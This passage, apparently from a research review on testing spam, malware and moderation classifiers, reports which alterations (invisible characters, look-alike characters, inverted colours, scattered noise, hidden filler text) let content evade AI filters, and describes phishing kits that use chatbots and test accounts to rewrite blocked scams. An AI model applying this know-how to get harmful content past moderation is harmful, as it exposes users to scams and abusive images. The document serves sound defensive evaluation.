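| Through one surrogate, no defence | 10 | 35% |
| Through 512 surrogates, with the secret key in place | 50 | 20% |

Some of the 20% may not be due to transfer, because random changes to many bytes also cause the defended model to make errors. But an attacker can change many more than 50 bytes as long as the malware still runs. Nasr and colleagues also warn that attacks developed on entirely unrelated models might transfer.

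The test of the whole Gmail system used only one file, a malicious PDF, which Gmail delivered to an account the researchers controlled. To get past Gmail's other checks, they had to change the file in a way that could stop some recipients' devices from opening it. The delivery proves that the whole system could fail, but one file is not enough to estimate how often.

### When one component outweighs the average

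The Gmail study shows why averaging over the parts of a system can be misleading. Suppose that a classifier sends each file to one of four specialised scanners. Each scanner misses 5% of the malware it specialises in and 95% of any other kind. The share of malware that passes is then:

Share misrouted × 95% + share routed correctly × 5%

The table applies this formula to three invented versions of the system. The average is the unweighted mean of five failure rates, one for the classifier and one for each scanner on its own kind of malware.

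| System | Misrouted | Missed by the right scanner | Average of the five parts | Malware that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 5% | 22% | 86% |
| Better scanners | 90% | 2.5% | 20% | 86% |
| Better classifier | 20% | 5% | 8% | 23% |

Halving the errors of all four scanners barely reduces the malware that gets through, because most of the malware never reaches the right scanner. Improving the classifier alone cuts the malware that gets through by almost three quarters. A tester therefore needs to know how the parts are connected before combining their scores.

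Accuracy on ordinary files does not show whether a system has this kind of weakness. According to Google figures quoted by Nasr and colleagues, Magika identified file types better than the rules it replaced and sent 11% more files to specialised scanners. However, it also gave attackers a new way to evade screening.

### Three phone apps

Salman and colleagues tested three apps that filter text messages: Mezo on Android, and SMS Shield and VeroSMS on the iPhone. They sent real messages from a newly registered SIM card and looked at the phone screen to see whether each app marked them as spam. Because they had to check every verdict by hand, they almost certainly didn't use the apps to develop the alterations, so the apps were probably true held-out detectors.

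The table shows the percentage of spam that each app missed, converted from the published detection rates. The last column repeats the panel means for the seven downloaded models in the same study.

| Alteration | Mezo | SMS Shield | VeroSMS | Mean of apps | Mean of downloaded models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 | 21.5 | 20.7 | 17.5 | 8.0 |
| Word substitution | 27.5 | 31.4 | 27.8 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
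| Visible symbols in place of letters | 33.8 | 30.2 | 29.6 | 31.2 | 31.0 |
| Inserted letters | 37.3 | 33.3 | 31.6 | 34.1 | 25.8 |
| Swapped letters | 35.3 | 36.8 | 30.3 | 34.1 | 29.7 |
| Deleted letters | 40.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 40.6 | 13.7 |
| Spaces inside words | 52.7 | 48.6 | 45.2 | 48.8 | 38.6 |
| Invisible characters | 57.4 | 54.8 | 53.7 | 55.3 | 30.1 |
| Look-alike characters | 58.8 | 57.3 | 59.6 | 58.6 | 59.3 |

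For look-alike characters, word substitution and visible symbols, the downloaded models predicted the apps' average miss rate to within a percentage point. Their predictions were far off for deleted letters, which were the least effective alteration against the models but the fourth most effective against the apps. Part of this gap exists because the apps miss more unaltered spam, but deleting letters also raised their miss rate by 23 percentage points, compared with 6 for the models.

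The models' results also underestimated how often the apps miss messages with invisible characters, with a mean of 30.1% against 55.3% for the apps. The apps' mean is at the top of the wide 95% interval around the models' mean, so the interval would have given readers some warning. The apps' rates are much closer together, all between 54% and 57%, so here the average describes each app well. The apps may use similar methods, but three are too few to represent all the others.

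Mezo performed best of the three apps on unaltered spam, but adding invisible characters let at least 52% of the messages it had caught get through, compared with at least 42% for each of the other two. Mezo also had the lowest false positive rate, at 4.1%, against 7.9% for SMS Shield and 13.0% for VeroSMS. VeroSMS therefore flagged about three times as many legitimate messages as Mezo while being only a little more robust.

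### Whether the altered message arrives

Salman and colleagues tested whether encoding changes survive delivery by sending ten messages for each class of change to an Android phone and an iPhone, over SMS and its internet-based successor, RCS. Invisible and look-alike characters arrived intact on both phones.

Reversed display order ranked first in the offline tests, getting an average of 59.6% of spam past the seven downloaded models, slightly more than look-alike characters did. However, the researchers could not deliver it intact because the sending app corrupted the messages. In the study's results for the phone apps, it also ranked first, but if the messages arrived corrupted, it is unclear what text the apps classified.

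The delivery check used one sending phone and one SIM card in one country, and other networks may remove or replace unusual characters. Phone companies also run their own filters, which look at routing, how many messages a sender sends and how similar they are. Salman and colleagues avoided these filters to test only how the apps classify text. Someone sending thousands of scam messages would have to get past both the phone companies' filters and the apps.

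### Three image-moderation services

Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, tested image-moderation services from Amazon, Google and OpenAI with seven simple alterations, such as blurring and changing colours. They made about 600,000 queries, probably most of them to OpenAI's service, which is free. The test measures how well the services withstand alterations anyone could make, but it doesn't measure transfer because it used no surrogate.

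The three services received the same 1,000 pornographic images. The table gives conditional evasion rates in per cent. The strength of the scattered dots varied by image, up to a limit on how much the picture could change.

| Alteration | Amazon | Google | OpenAI | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 1.8 | 1.1 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Swapped colour channels | 3.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Inverted colours | 44.0 | 6.3 | 8.1 | 19.5 |
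| Scattered black and white dots | 45.5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 35.9 |

The mean of 19.5% for inverted colours isn't typical of any of the services, because Amazon's result accounts for most of it. Scattered dots are a more general problem, since they got at least 30% of the flagged images past every service.

OpenAI's service missed 88 of the 1,000 unaltered images, and Google's missed 15. If those images still passed with inverted colours, OpenAI's service would let through about 162 inverted images in total and Google's about 77. OpenAI's total would be about twice as high, even though the share of initially caught images that passed after inversion differs by less than two percentage points between the services.

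The services may also have had different false positive rates. Alecci and colleagues counted an image as flagged if Amazon's service attached any warning label, or if Google's rated a harmful category as at least "likely", and they did not calibrate the services on legitimate images. Amazon's 44.0% is more striking because an image counted as a success only if it received no warning at all.

The comparison by type of harm covers only OpenAI's service. Inverting the colours of images the service had flagged got 8.1% of the pornographic images past it, 21.5% of the memes from a hate speech research collection, and 34.7% of the images from a mixed set of sexual, violent and self-harm content. Within the mixed set, self-harm images were the easiest to get through and violent images were usually the hardest. A platform for teenagers that relied on the result for pornography would underestimate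 its exposure to self-harm images.

Alecci and colleagues limited the damage to the images using a mathematical measure of similarity rather than human judgement. An inverted picture may be recognisable but much less appealing, so some images that evaded detection might be of little use to a sender. In a separate test with no limit on the damage, strong enough random noise got every flagged pornographic image past OpenAI's service. Noise that strong may have ruined the images, so the 100% is not a meaningful evasion rate.

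NIST's evidence on phishing pages suggests that real senders use similarly simple methods. Testing a panel only with alterations developed on surrogates could therefore miss weaknesses that senders already exploit.

### Kits that test messages before sending them

Some criminals now buy software that automates the trial and error of getting past spam filters. Udinmwen (2026), in *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams*, describes TheMailer, a $6,000 kit that tests scam emails against filters and rewrites the blocked ones. Jian and colleagues simulated the same cycle of rewriting and feedback in EvoHarmBench.

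Such a kit depends on transfer if the sender tests rewritten messages on surrogates, meaning filters other than the one the recipient's provider uses. If the sender emails test accounts at the recipient's provider, the feedback comes from the target itself. SpamGPT, a kit that appeared in 2025, could work in this second way. TechRadar reported that it sends test messages and checks whether they land in the inbox or the spam folder.

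The security company Abnormal AI describes another kit, InboxPrime AI, which checks whether emails are likely to be delivered and sends them through live Gmail accounts. The kit can switch between stolen or disposable accounts. This weakens account suspension, one of a platform's main protections against repeated testing, because a sender with many accounts can keep going after losing one.

These kits are a reason not to rely on transfer scores alone. In a held-out test, the sender never learns the target's verdict, but many buyers of such kits may learn it easily. In EvoHarmBench, rewriting against the target's own answers produced about twice the gain of rewriting against another company's model. A low score on transferred evasion could therefore falsely reassure a platform whose users face senders with test accounts.

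SpamGPT's sellers call it "a game-changer for cybercriminals", according to Security Boulevard's *SpamGPT Amps Up Enterprise Email Security Threats* (2025), but their advertising doesn't establish how well the kits work. The researchers who describe these kits also have commercial interests. For example, Daniel Kelley, who wrote about SpamGPT for the security company Varonis, recommends AI-powered email security as one of the defences.

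### Old methods in large campaigns

Phishing emails in 2026 also contain alterations that have been known for years. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-фильтр почты обвели вокруг пальца тем же трюком, что и в нулевых*, reports that the email-security company Barracuda had found more than a million shopping-themed phishing emails since April containing filler text, harmless words that the filter processes but the reader can't see. This is a version of the padding that Wittel and Wu tested in 2004, but hidden so that it doesn't put readers off.

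Barracuda says that conventional email gateways can now find hidden text, while AI-based systems usually treat all the text in an email alike unless they are trained not to. This explanation is plausible and fits what Yang and colleagues found when they mixed toxic words with harmless text. But Barracuda sells email security, and its count of phishing emails doesn't compare the two kinds of filter.

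Senders have returned to invisible characters on an even larger scale. The Hacker News' *Phishing Campaign Sends Millions of Emails Using Invisible Unicode to Evade Filters* (2026) relays a Microsoft report on a campaign that used them to split financial words. At its height, the campaign sent between 1 million and 2.37 million messages per weekday, and volume fell sharply after 15 May. Microsoft points out that any system that normalises the text first recovers the whole words, so the senders probably expected some filters not to do this.

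Both campaigns suggest that laboratory tests of simple text changes are still worthwhile, even though language models can now rewrite whole messages. The campaigns don't confirm the success rates measured in the laboratory. A campaign that lasts for months may be making money, but sending email is so cheap that even a very low success rate could keep it going. The sharp fall in May could mean that filters had adapted or that the sender had moved on.

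### Why these reports don't give a success rate

Security companies mostly count the messages they recognise, but an evasion rate also depends on the ones they miss. If Barracuda reported one million emails with hidden filler, it would have missed about 10,000 others if it recognised 99% of such emails, or another million if it recognised half.

Reports of successful defence have a similar problem, because a provider can report only the campaigns it notices. Microsoft (2025) described blocking a campaign to steal passwords that had probably used AI-written code to disguise its harmful content. This shows that AI-assisted evasion can fail, but not how often it does. A provider could estimate that rate better by searching the mail it has already delivered each time it learns to recognise a new alteration, though it would still miss alterations that nobody had discovered.

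Proofpoint's *2026* (2026), published on 4 December under the heading "The Year of AI Slop", argues that AI is changing email threats but that the reality is "much sloppier" than the hype. Proofpoint sells email protection, so it has a commercial interest in how customers see the threat, although it could also gain by exaggerating it. Its account is compatible with the reports on phishing kits, because a few skilled senders can use good tools while many others produce crude messages. It also suggests that laboratory scores may not predict how detectors perform on ordinary spam.

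After a scam message gets past the filter, it still has to persuade the recipient. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent phishing emails to 7,700 participants. Emails that a language model had tailored to the recipient, for about $0.03 each, got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones, whether people or a language model had written the generic emails. If clicks triple, a tailored message that passes 20% of filters does as much harm as a generic one that passes 60%, even though the generic one would seem three times as dangerous judged by evasion rate alone.

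### What text-only panels leave out

Testing a panel of text classifiers covers only some of the signals a platform can use to detect spam and abuse. Barracuda recommends also checking the sender's reputation, the links in an email and any difference between its visible and hidden text. Social media platforms can look at an account's age, followers and past activity, none of which changes when a sender rewords a post.

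Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, compared three classifiers on 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. The first used the text of each account's profile description and one of its posts. The second, which Katyal calls behavioural, used the account's age, activity, followers, profile settings and the form of its name. The third used all of this information.

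Katyal simulated rewriting in two ways. The realistic version removed some links, hashtags, mentions and capital letters from the bots' posts. The strongest version left the text unchanged and replaced the measurements that the classifier takes from it with values typical of human accounts. Neither used a language model. The table's shares of bots missed are calculated from Katyal's published scores.

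| Classifier | AUROC: none | AUROC: realistic | AUROC: strongest | Bots missed: none | Bots missed: realistic | Bots missed: strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.842 | 0.785 | 0.466 | 32% | 44% | 93% |
| Behaviour | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.981 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Both | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.978 | 10% | 11% | 14% |

The drop to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing, is a worst-case estimate, and the effect of rewriting by a real language model would probably fall between the two simulations. The combined classifier's AUROC barely changed, but the share of bots it missed rose from about 10% to 14%, slightly more than the behavioural classifier missed alone. Including text therefore helped against ordinary bots but made detection slightly worse under the strongest attack, although the combined classifier started with fewer false positives.

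Katyal altered only text, and the behavioural classifier doesn't use the text of posts, so its score of 0.981 could not have changed. The steady score is therefore not evidence that the classifier resists evasion. A bot operator can fill in a profile, buy followers or buy an old account. Katyal acknowledges the trade in aged accounts but did not test its effect.

The data also make bots look easier to spot than they probably are now. The data are from 2017 and 2018, before Twitter sold verification badges, and 46% of the human accounts had a badge compared with 1% of the bots. Many of the people were probably public figures, whose accounts look nothing like a new bot's. Ordinary new users would be harder to tell apart from bots.

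The vendor Proofpoint believes that AI-written phishing is weakening systems that rely on behaviour alone, according to The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026). Proofpoint promotes its own detection of a message's intent instead. This doesn't directly contradict Katyal, who studied the history of social media accounts and not email, but it is another reason not to assume that attackers can't manipulate behavioural signals.

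Text-only scores can therefore overstate the danger when a platform would have caught the sender by other means, and understate it when senders also change accounts, links or layout. Adding a behavioural detector to a panel of text detectors doesn't solve this by itself. If nine text detectors pass 50% of reworded messages on average, and a tenth detector flags every sender from account history alone, the panel mean falls to 45% even though none of the text detectors has improved. To learn how well the tenth detector resists evasion, the tester has to let the attacker alter the accounts as well as the messages.
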